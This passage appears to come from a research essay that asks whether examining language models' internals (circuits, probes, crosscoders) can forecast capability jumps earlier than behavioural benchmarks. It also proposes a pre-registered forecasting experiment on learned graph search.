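| Gemma-3 at the line break | Rhyme readable from 1 billion parameters, used only at 27 billion | Rhyming ability by size not reported | Readable before used, but unknown relative to behaviour |

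None of these cases clearly shows learned search or latent planning inside a model before its behaviour gave any sign of it. On the forgotten puzzles, the chess network looked ahead correctly but still chose the wrong move, which is another case of an internal sign of search without success.

In sparse parity and remainder addition, by contrast, the weights changed long before accuracy did. Part of the difference may come from how closely researchers looked. In the small networks, they could follow a known solution in detail throughout training. The Qwen-3 models go from no correct uses of "an" at 1.7 billion parameters to some at 4 billion, and researchers would have missed a precursor that formed at a size in between. Not finding an earlier internal change in these studies is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

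The choice of method also affects how early a warning can come. Patching avoids the false alarms that a probe can produce, but it succeeds only if the output changes in the expected way, so it will fail on a model that can't yet rhyme, even if the model represents the rhyme internally. In the smallest Qwen3 model, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in only 1% of samples, and Hanna and Ameisen found that models of that size usually fail to rhyme at all. A causal test like this can confirm a mechanism, but it will rarely give a warning much earlier than a good behavioural test. Amplifying features is a possible compromise, because it can reveal a connection that is still too weak to change the model's answer on its own.

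## Can existing models foretell the next one, when it is larger or trained differently?

A developer planning a new model has to assume that what researchers have learned from existing networks will carry over to it. This assumption is safest when the new model is a larger version of the old ones, trained the same way. It is much riskier when the training method changes, and such a change is the leading explanation for the faster progress in AI since 2024.

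### Circuits that carry over to larger models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, indirect object identification, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

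The circuit for this task works in three steps. Induction heads and, in most of the models, other heads that detect repeated words identify that John has appeared twice. A second group of heads uses this to direct attention away from John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, while other heads lower John's score.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether models of different sizes follow the same steps by measuring how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the final step and generally more than 50% at the others. These shares stayed stable during training, even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over.

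Name-mover heads also appeared at a similar point in training whatever the model's size, after 2 to 8 billion tokens, either as the model learned the task or just before. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found a similar regularity in previous-token heads, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at around 2 billion tokens, somewhat earlier in the larger models, though their position in the network varied more than their timing. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what effect they have.

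Someone who had studied the 160-million-parameter model could therefore have forecast how a much larger Pythia model would solve the task, and roughly when it would learn to. But forecasting the timing didn't require knowing the circuit, because performance also improved after training on similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. The one surprise was that the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the task more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of the smallest model that could learn it. Tigges and colleagues didn't analyse the circuits of those two models, so we don't know whether they would have explained the delay.

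### When the same mechanism is hard to recognise

To use a warning sign from one model in another, a forecaster has to recognise the mechanism even when it looks different. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that comparing circuits can suggest differences in mechanism that don't exist. They used an automated method to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, and varied how common the tokens in the prompts were. Rare and common tokens gave circuits with different connections. However, connections found only with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

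Even repeated extractions with equally common tokens gave different circuits, because the network contains redundant routes and the method selects among them. A forecaster who compared circuits only by their connections could report a new mechanism in a larger model when nothing important had changed.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for familiar attention patterns in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the three models from Xu's study of when circuits form. Xu then removed the heads that showed each pattern and measured the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points:

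| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models contain heads that attend to the correct name, as name-mover heads do. Removing them hurt OLMoE's performance, as expected, but made Pythia 1B slightly more accurate. In OLMo, removing them lowered accuracy by 17 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 10, so the drop is only weak evidence that these heads matter. Across four tasks and three models, Xu found no two cases in which the same group of heads was the most important and had a similar effect.

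Xu's result for Pythia seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-mover heads account for much of the performance in models of several sizes, but the two studies chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if removing it also hurt performance, whereas Xu selected heads by their attention and then tested them. When Xu removed the heads for the correct name and the repeated name together, Pythia's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, and on average it favoured the wrong name. The late heads therefore contribute, but other parts of the network can compensate when only some of them are missing.

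Xu's experiment shows that an attention pattern identified in one model can't serve as a warning sign in another until someone has tested what the heads do there, which can't happen before the new model exists. The models differ in architecture and training data, so the experiment doesn't show that circuits change with size alone.

### A mechanism that no smaller model contains

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do. They found that once models have a mechanism, it tends to persist, but a break in a capability trend may involve a mechanism that appears for the first time. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models can't do and which can be solved in more ways, will follow different trends.

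Inspecting smaller models can't reveal a mechanism that none of them contains, such as Gemma-3-27B's use of the rhyme stored at the line break. But a forecaster who knew the full mechanism could check which of its parts a smaller model already had. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification uses induction heads, which also serve other purposes and so might appear before the full circuit. Finding these parts would suggest only that a larger model could learn the whole mechanism, not that it would, as with the layer counts for graph search.

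### How much faster progress has become

Changes in training method are a further problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 after.

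A forecaster who extended the earlier trend beyond April 2024 would have been about 7 points too low after one year and 14 points too low after two, which is nearly a year's progress at the new rate. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

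These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023, which help determine the earlier trend, are highly uncertain. Its scores for individual models also have wide error ranges. The range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 133 to 138 points, which equals about four months of progress.

A forecaster could easily mistake a revised measurement for a break in a capability trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. After updating its tests, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with its previous estimate of 165 days. The new trend is steeper because METR measured the same models again with more tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4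 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours less reliable, so its tests might not clearly show if progress sped up again beyond that point. The longest time horizon in the series, measured in April 2026, is about 17 hours, according to the website Globaia.

A recent forecast underestimated progress on a narrower measure, how well models do without writing out any reasoning. Extrapolating a trend from seven years of data, up to April 2026, a group of forecasters gave a median prediction that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about five months later, in September 2026. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same forecasters put its time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably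 between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly reached the limit of their tests, but even the bottom of the range is above what they had expected by 2028.

### Did reasoning training cause the change?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely, without anyone having to supply the steps.

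Epoch AI says only that the faster progress "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, also from Epoch AI, goes further and finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examines, "seemingly driven by reasoning models". It fits several types of curve to past data and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit.

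The dates don't fully fit this explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that METR's faster trend began in February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Several models without reasoning training also lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024, and reasoning training could explain the whole break only if this later date is right.

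The difference between 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others is better evidence, but it may overstate the effect of the training method. If developers put their largest budgets and best data into reasoning models after 2024, the other models would have fallen behind for those reasons too. Reasoning training probably caused a large part of the change, but these data can't show how much.

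### Why a developer's choice may leave no trace

Reasoning training usually starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. After training a base model, a developer might use reinforcement learning on it or release it as it is. The base model's weights are the same in either case, so even someone who understood them perfectly could not tell from them which the developer will do.

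An existing model's weights could support at most a conditional forecast, such as "if someone trains this model with reinforcement learning, it will become much better at mathematics". Forecasting a break also requires predicting that developers will invent the method, get it to work and spend enough on it.

Spending data can sometimes support a forecast without any knowledge of the network. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

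Developers can expand a new training method very quickly at first, but not for long, because each tenfold increase adds more to total compute than the last. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the original training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%, but the next raises it by 82%. A forecast based on this pattern may be wrong about the date, but it predicts a break and gives a reason for it.

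Reinforcement learning can also produce abrupt changes within a single run. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports runs in which a model made little progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. This happened in two model families, on tasks that included writing code to simulate bouncing balls. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures instead of just strengthening old ones.

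But strengthening an old procedure can produce the same curve. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and its odds of success double every 10 training steps. It will succeed 0.3% of the time after 50 steps, 9% after 100 and 77% after 150. A graph of its success rate would show a plateau and then a jump, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally at the start.

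### Were the reasoning steps already in the base model?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a base model already has, the base model might show signs of the coming improvement. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs by giving base models and their reasoning-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds 2% of the time per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

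The reasoning-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24.

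They conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied made correct reasoning more frequent but added no fundamentally new reasoning. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can add new reasoning patterns.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the models' activations. They used these to sort the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they calculated a steering pattern that makes a base model more likely to reason in that way.

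In a hybrid of the two models, the base model wrote the text, but wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's choice, the reasoning model's activations determined which pattern to add. On mathematics tests, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model had been trained only by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it had been trained wholly or partly on written examples of reasoning.

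On GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 70%, its hybrid 96% and the reasoning model 97%. Venhoff and colleagues needed to intervene on only 5% to 12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning. When they chose the category at random in two of these models, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. This suggests the base model could already carry out many of the steps, and that reinforcement learning taught it when to use them.

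The low figure for the other models is harder to interpret. Training on examples may have taught them new kinds of reasoning, or the method may have failed to find the right patterns, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The result is also limited as a guide to reasoning models in general, since developers can combine both kinds of training. QwQ-32B, the only model in the study trained both ways, behaved like those trained on examples.

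Some of the reinforcement-learning runs may have changed their models too little to be a fair test. Many of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues examined came from a collection called SimpleRL-Zoo. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which models from this collection had almost the same activations as their base models on a set of safety prompts. The paper warns against generalizing this result to reinforcement learning as a whole, and longer or different training might still add more.

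Other work suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on when and how developers use it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a base model raised the model's success on GSM8K with one attempt and with 32. When the researchers first trained the model on worked examples, reinforcement learning raised its success with one attempt but lowered it with 32. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher model gave a little help on problems at the edge of the trained model's ability, which improved success over 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

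All this evidence came after the first reasoning models. Venhoff and colleagues needed a finished reasoning model to calculate their patterns and to decide when to add them, so nobody with only the base model could have built the hybrid. Sampling a base model hundreds of times was possible earlier and would have shown that it could occasionally solve many problems it usually got wrong, but not that a new training method would soon make those successes routine.

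### Forecasting what training will add

Now that the method is known, a forecaster can ask what it will do for a particular base model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested two possible signs of future improvement: whether the model can carry out each step of a task separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution in many attempts.

Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 10 counting as 0. Applied in that order, they turn 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu taught the operations separately to three small language models, gave some copies examples of combined problems, and then trained every copy by reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate with one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

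| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three of these models could perform both operations almost perfectly before reinforcement learning, but without training examples that combined the operations, two of them never learned to combine them. A forecaster who found both operations in a model and predicted that it would soon combine them would have been wrong in those two cases.

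Occasional success before reinforcement learning predicted improvement better. Qu also trained copies that had learned only one operation separately. Of all 18 versions of the models, nine had solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. Of the other nine, only the Gemma model with no combined examples improved.

A larger sample would probably have revealed the exception. This Gemma model had made 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 problems used for reinforcement learning, and had solved six of them at least once. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about 0.005%. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in Qu's test would have had about a 64% chance of producing no successes.

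Testing the operations separately also missed some ability. Some copies had seen the second operation only inside 300 combined examples. They almost always failed to do it alone but could sometimes use it within a complete solution, and reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%. Qu measured components only through behaviour, on simple artificial tasks, so these results don't rule out a better internal signal. A useful signal would have to show whether the model can both perform the operations and connect them.

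Forecasting is harder on ordinary mathematics problems. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 training runs, most of them by different research groups, on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters, to see which of the competition problems the base models rarely solved would show the most improvement. Runs on the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. From this, Duan calculated that an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average improvement. But the improvements in one base model had a correlation of only 0.25 with those in the other, so which problems improve depends heavily on the base model.

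The signals Duan tested included the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. Even combined, they explained only 30% of the predictable variation in one base model and 24% in the other. Results from a single earlier training run predicted a new run better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals.

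Much of what training will improve depends on the base model, and Duan's behavioural measures miss most of it. Signals from the models' activations might predict more, but Duan didn't test any. The best predictor, an earlier run, exists only after someone has used the method on the same base model, so it could not have been used to anticipate the first reasoning models.

### What developers track

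OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-4 relied on loss and pass rates. Anthropic also tracks its pace of progress with a behavioural measure, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Globaia. Anthropic published a figure in Haiku 5.5's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

Globaia summarises an independent assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled. Its figure for the benchmark trend was higher than the system card's, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. People outside a company may therefore see a break in the trend later than those inside, even when everyone uses the same index. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

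None of these measures uses a model's internals, though developers may use internal signals privately.

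## What evidence would show that looking inside gives earlier warning?

None of the internal signals described so far has beaten a strong behavioural measure at forecasting a capability that the signal's designers had not already studied. Researchers could test whether one can on small networks now, but it would be hard to rule out the many ways a signal can look better than it is.

### Rules to fix before the test

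A researcher who defines the event after seeing the curves can choose a definition that makes the warning look early. Billa's collapse, for example, looked like a reliable warning when accuracy defined the event, but not when log-probability did. Howe first dated the event to when a run reached half its maximum score, but dropped this rule after an outlier late in training distorted it. A monitor couldn't have used the rule anyway, since nobody knows the maximum until the run ends. A fixed standard, such as 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row, avoids both problems.

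Researchers also have to decide in advance which internal quantities and thresholds will count as a warning. If a developer watches 1,000 quantities and each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by accident during a run, about ten will cross by accident in an average run. The developer can easily pick out afterwards one that crossed just before a jump in capability.

Researchers can compare two alarms' lead times fairly only after setting both alarms to the same false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate takes many negative runs, meaning runs with no break in the trend. If an alarm stays silent in five negative runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, the alarm would have to stay silent in 59 negative runs out of 59.

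Some runs look negative only because the developer stopped them too early, so an alarm in one of them may be correct. Howe separates these from runs designed so that the capability can't form. The most useful negative runs are like the one Howe built, in which the precursor forms but the capability can't.

Probes should be paired with causal tests because they can detect information that a model barely uses, as they did with the rhymes at the line break in the Qwen and Llama models. To test a precursor, researchers could pause training when the alarm goes off, reset the weights that produce the precursor, and resume training. If the precursor helps produce the capability, the capability should arrive later than it does when they reset an equally large set of unrelated weights. A signal can forecast well without passing this test, but if it plays no part in producing the capability, there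 is less reason to expect it to keep working when the training recipe changes.

The test also needs several seeds at each of several model sizes, because Zhao and colleagues could get either a sharp jump or a smooth trend from the same experiment, depending on which seeds they followed from one size to the next. Finally, the signal should work on a capability that researchers did not use to choose it. Otherwise they may have learned about induction or remainder addition without finding a way to forecast other capabilities.

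### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate alarm will give mostly false warnings if the events it detects are rare. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 capabilities, 20 of which will appear in the coming period. An alarm that catches 90% of those will give 18 correct warnings. If it also goes off for 5% of the other 980, it will give 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its warnings will be correct.

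| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88 | 17% |
| 5% | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 10 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 95% |

The top row uses the highest false-alarm rate compatible with Howe's 33 negative runs, none of which set off an alarm. Half of the alarms would be right if the rate were about 1.8%, and showing that it is this low would take about 160 negative runs without an alarm.

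An alarm that is right 27% of the time is still useful. It raises the probability that the capability will appear from 2% to 27%, which could justify an expensive follow-up test. The probability falls to 0.2% if the alarm doesn't go off. The same calculation applies to behavioural alarms.

Understanding could also help by shortening the list. If a theory correctly showed that 900 of the 1,000 capabilities were out of reach for the planned architecture, the same alarm applied to the remaining 100 would be right 82% of the time. But a forecaster might be able to shorten the list without such a theory, by looking at the order in which earlier models learned their skills.

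### Why the behavioural rival must be strong

Comparing a linear probe with a model's unaided answers gives the probe an advantage, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples of the task and the model has to answer without them.

Suppose a model choosing among ten routes picks the right one 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. A probe trained on 1,000 solved problems identifies the right route from the model's activations 80% of the time. The model may contain a search whose result it can't yet use. But if fine-tuning on those 1,000 problems also raises the model's score to 80%, a purely behavioural test would have given the same warning. The probe should therefore be compared with the same checkpoint fine-tuned on the same examples, with equal effort spent on choosing good settings for each. The probe gives earlier warning only if it succeeds at a checkpoint where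 the fine-tuned copy still fails.

The comparison should also include answer probabilities and repeated sampling. Repeated sampling helps little when there are only ten possible answers, but averaging over many problems works better. On 10,000 problems, a chance-level score of 10% has a typical sampling error of only 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 12% would be clear.

Fine-tuning can also mislead, because it may teach a skill that the model had not begun to learn and so set off the behavioural alarm too easily. Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning an untrained network and a model from a negative run on the same examples.

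Fine-tuning can also miss an ability. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) fine-tuned language models to find paths through graphs without writing out any steps. Models trained directly on problems six, seven or eight steps deep never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems solved some problems at those depths. A forecaster who fine-tuned only on the hardest problems would have concluded that the ability was out of reach, so the behavioural team needs examples of graded difficulty.

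A probe that gave warning only as early as fine-tuning does would not support the case for earlier warning. It could still be worth using, because training a small classifier at each checkpoint takes much less compute than fine-tuning a copy of the model.

### An experiment on learned search

The graphs that Xu and colleagues used would suit a decisive experiment. In each graph, several chains of equal length lead away from a start point, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The network must name the first point on that chain. The chains look alike from the start, so the network has to trace the whole chain. Longer chains require a deeper search, and adding more chains lowers the score from guessing.

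Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters on one chain length at a time. It learned to search three steps deep but failed at four, and adding layers or attention heads didn't help. In most runs it first learned to name any point next to the start, which scores no better than guessing. It then either found the full solution and reached a perfect score, or memorised the training graphs. A useful precursor would have to appear while the score was still at the guessing level.

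*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* shows that networks learn much deeper searches when their training includes easy problems as well as hard ones. The organisers could therefore control whether search develops by changing the mix of easy and hard problems. They would first run a pilot, keeping the results secret from the forecasters, to find a search depth that the smallest networks never reach and the largest usually do. They would vary the number of layers as well as parameters, since extra parameters alone may not be enough for deeper search.

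The forecasters would receive several seeds of each network below the jump. They would first predict the smallest size at which more than half of the seeds succeed. They would then receive checkpoints from the larger networks during training and predict the step at which each network would reach the fixed standard.

The organisers would mix in blocked runs of four kinds:

- Some networks would have too few layers for the target depth. Theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.
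- Some would train on graphs in which a label marks the right chain, so that searching brings no benefit.
- Some would train only on short chains. This is the trap, because short chains reward the early parts of a search, but the networks would probably not extend it to the target depth.
- Some would have enough layers but train on a single, difficult chain length. Xu and colleagues got their small transformer to search six steps deep between two chains by teaching it to write out the steps and then gradually removing them. It therefore had room for a deeper search than it found by itself.

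Networks of the last kind would be the hardest to recognise, because their architecture could support the capability. The organisers should train some of the blocked networks for perhaps ten times as long, to check that they aren't just slow to develop it. If an alarm didn't go off in any of 60 runs of one kind, they could show that its false-alarm rate for that kind of failure is below 5%.

The mechanistic team would need a signal it could measure at every checkpoint with little compute. The tracing method in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* can identify the search algorithm, but it requires many runs of the network. For a six-layer network that reads 128 tokens, it takes about 98,000 runs per example for each input feature tested. The team could use the method on a few finished networks and then choose a simpler signal to track.

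One candidate is the share of attention that goes to connections on the correct path. This share is 1/k if the network spreads its attention evenly across k chains. Xu and colleagues found that it stayed near 1/k in networks that failed and rose well above that level in networks that could search among three or more chains. With two chains, however, it was close to one half whether the network succeeded or failed, so a team relying on this measure alone would miss every success. The researchers suggest that the network can follow one chain and, if that doesn't reach the goal, choose the other by elimination.

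A behavioural team, using fine-tuning, answer probabilities and repeated sampling, would compete against the mechanistic team. A third team would use only unexplained internal statistics. All three would have the same labelled examples and computing budget. A simple baseline would forecast each event from the timing of events in earlier runs.

Each team would submit its forecasts to an outside body before the results existed. A forecast would give a probability to each range of sizes or steps, and to the capability never appearing. A team that gave the actual outcome probability p would receive a penalty of −ln p, so confident mistakes would bring large penalties. The penalty would be 0.51 for a team that gave the outcome 60%, and 1.61 for one that gave it 20%.

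The organisers would then change the training recipe, for example by using a new learning rate or architecture, and ask each team to state in advance whether its method still applied. They could also write each connection in the graph as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", though networks learned this version much as they learned the symbolic one. A puzzle that requires search but doesn't give the network a graph would be a harder test of whether the signal works on a new capability.

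### What the results would mean

Each of the three readings of "needed" predicts a different result:

| Reading | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forecast a break without understanding its mechanism | Only the mechanistic team beats the baseline, on many different tasks |
| Understanding gives earlier or more reliable warning | Other teams also beat the baseline, but at the same false-alarm rate the mechanistic team has longer lead times or misses fewer events |
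| Understanding is needed to know that a trend still applies | The teams do equally well until the recipe changes, and then only the mechanistic team correctly identifies which forecasts to withdraw |

No number of such results could prove the strongest reading, because a better behavioural method might always turn up.

All three readings would be weaker if the behavioural team matched the mechanistic team's lead times and false-alarm rate in every round, and was just as good at judging when its forecasts had stopped applying. They would also be weaker if the unexplained statistics won, though that would show that looking inside is worthwhile. If no team beat the baseline, we would learn little about which approach is better.

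Results from tiny networks would still leave doubts about the largest language models. Howe points out that developers of those models have only one run to study and no blocked version of it. Researchers could make the experiment somewhat more realistic by repeating the forecasts, including the blocked runs, on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the graph problems, they saw the same rise to guessing level, followed by either a full solution or failure.

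### Computations that nobody has named

In this experiment the forecasters know to look for search. The hardest case is a new computation that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers might still detect it by comparing checkpoints to see what has changed.

One tool for this is a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several models or checkpoints with a single shared list of features. For an input x, it calculates

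f(x) = σ(Σ_c W_c·a_c(x) + b)

and then reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint c as

â_c(x) = V_c·f(x) + d_c

Here a_c(x) stands for the activations at checkpoint c, and f(x) lists how active each feature is. The function σ keeps most features at zero, and the crosscoder learns the weights W_c and V_c and the constants b and d_c. Each feature has its own column in V_c, and the length of that column shows how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint c. If the length is near zero at step 10,000 and large at step 20,000, the feature formed in between, and researchers can detect this without having named the feature beforehand.

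In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most of the features that formed during training began forming around step 1,000, and features that an AI model rated as more complex tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity explained only about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

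Their method works in hindsight. The sum in the first equation runs over every checkpoint, so the features the crosscoder learns to detect in early checkpoints depend on the finished model. A developer could train a new crosscoder on the checkpoints available so far, but would have to show that it also detects new features early.

The timing for induction isn't encouraging either. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, most of the features classed as induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Smaller Pythia models learn to copy repeated patterns at about step 1,000. If the larger model learned this on a similar schedule, most of its induction features formed well after it could already copy.

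Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, chose checkpoints by looking for shifts in accuracy and activations, so their study doesn't test early warning. But it does show that treating every new feature as a warning would have produced repeated false alarms. Pythia 1B had learned most of a grammar test by 4 billion tokens, but new features that affected its answers kept appearing up to 286 billion, while its accuracy hardly changed.

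The most promising result comes from comparing different models rather than checkpoints. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the feature list for features found in only one of the two models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found such a feature that they had not known to look for. Changing its activity turned the model's refusals of requests for copyrighted text on or off. This shows that the method can reveal an unexpected behaviour, though in this case the finished model already had it.

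Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for initial screening. They also warn that a feature unique to one model doesn't show that the other lacks the concept, since the other may represent the concept differently. Some features appeared in only two of three training runs of the crosscoder. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that a common way of training crosscoders produced many of the features that seemed new after chat training. Another training method largely avoided this problem.

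Base rates are a more serious problem here than for named capabilities. Suppose 6,000 features are new and five of them belong to an important new computation. A screen that catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 300 false alarms, and only 1.5% of the features it flags will be important. Someone would then have to interpret each flagged feature.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need later checkpoints. They train a separate feature list at each checkpoint and match features across checkpoints if they are active on the same tokens. New features formed about 40 times more slowly after the first 1% of training, so an unusual burst later in a run might stand out. They could also use activity at step 1,000 to predict which features would last. When they compared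 a feature that lasted with one that didn't, the prediction ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. But this method only forecasts whether existing features will last, so it doesn't predict when new ones will form.

The method Stecher and colleagues use could also miss rare skills. It counts a feature as present only if it is active on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 tokens. A feature for a skill that matters for 0.1% of tokens would be active on about 20 of them, below the required 100. A lower threshold would catch it but would probably also let in more noise.

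A network could develop a new computation by combining existing features in a new way. In the graph networks, for example, attention performs search by merging sets of reachable points. A tool that reads the activations of one layer might detect only the result of such a computation.

Researchers could test interpretability methods by hiding a new task in the training data. They might add graph problems in an unfamiliar notation to 0.1% of the training text in half of their runs, without telling the forecasters about the task. The forecasters would have to identify the new computation before accuracy on these problems rose, after examining no more than, say, 100 features. They would also have to avoid reporting such a computation in the other runs.

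This test would compare the crosscoder with a behavioural method that also doesn't require a named task. Bayazit and colleagues describe one called POLCA, which uses changes in loss during training to find hidden transitions among similar examples. If POLCA picked out the graph problems as early as the crosscoder did, comparing features would have given no earlier warning.
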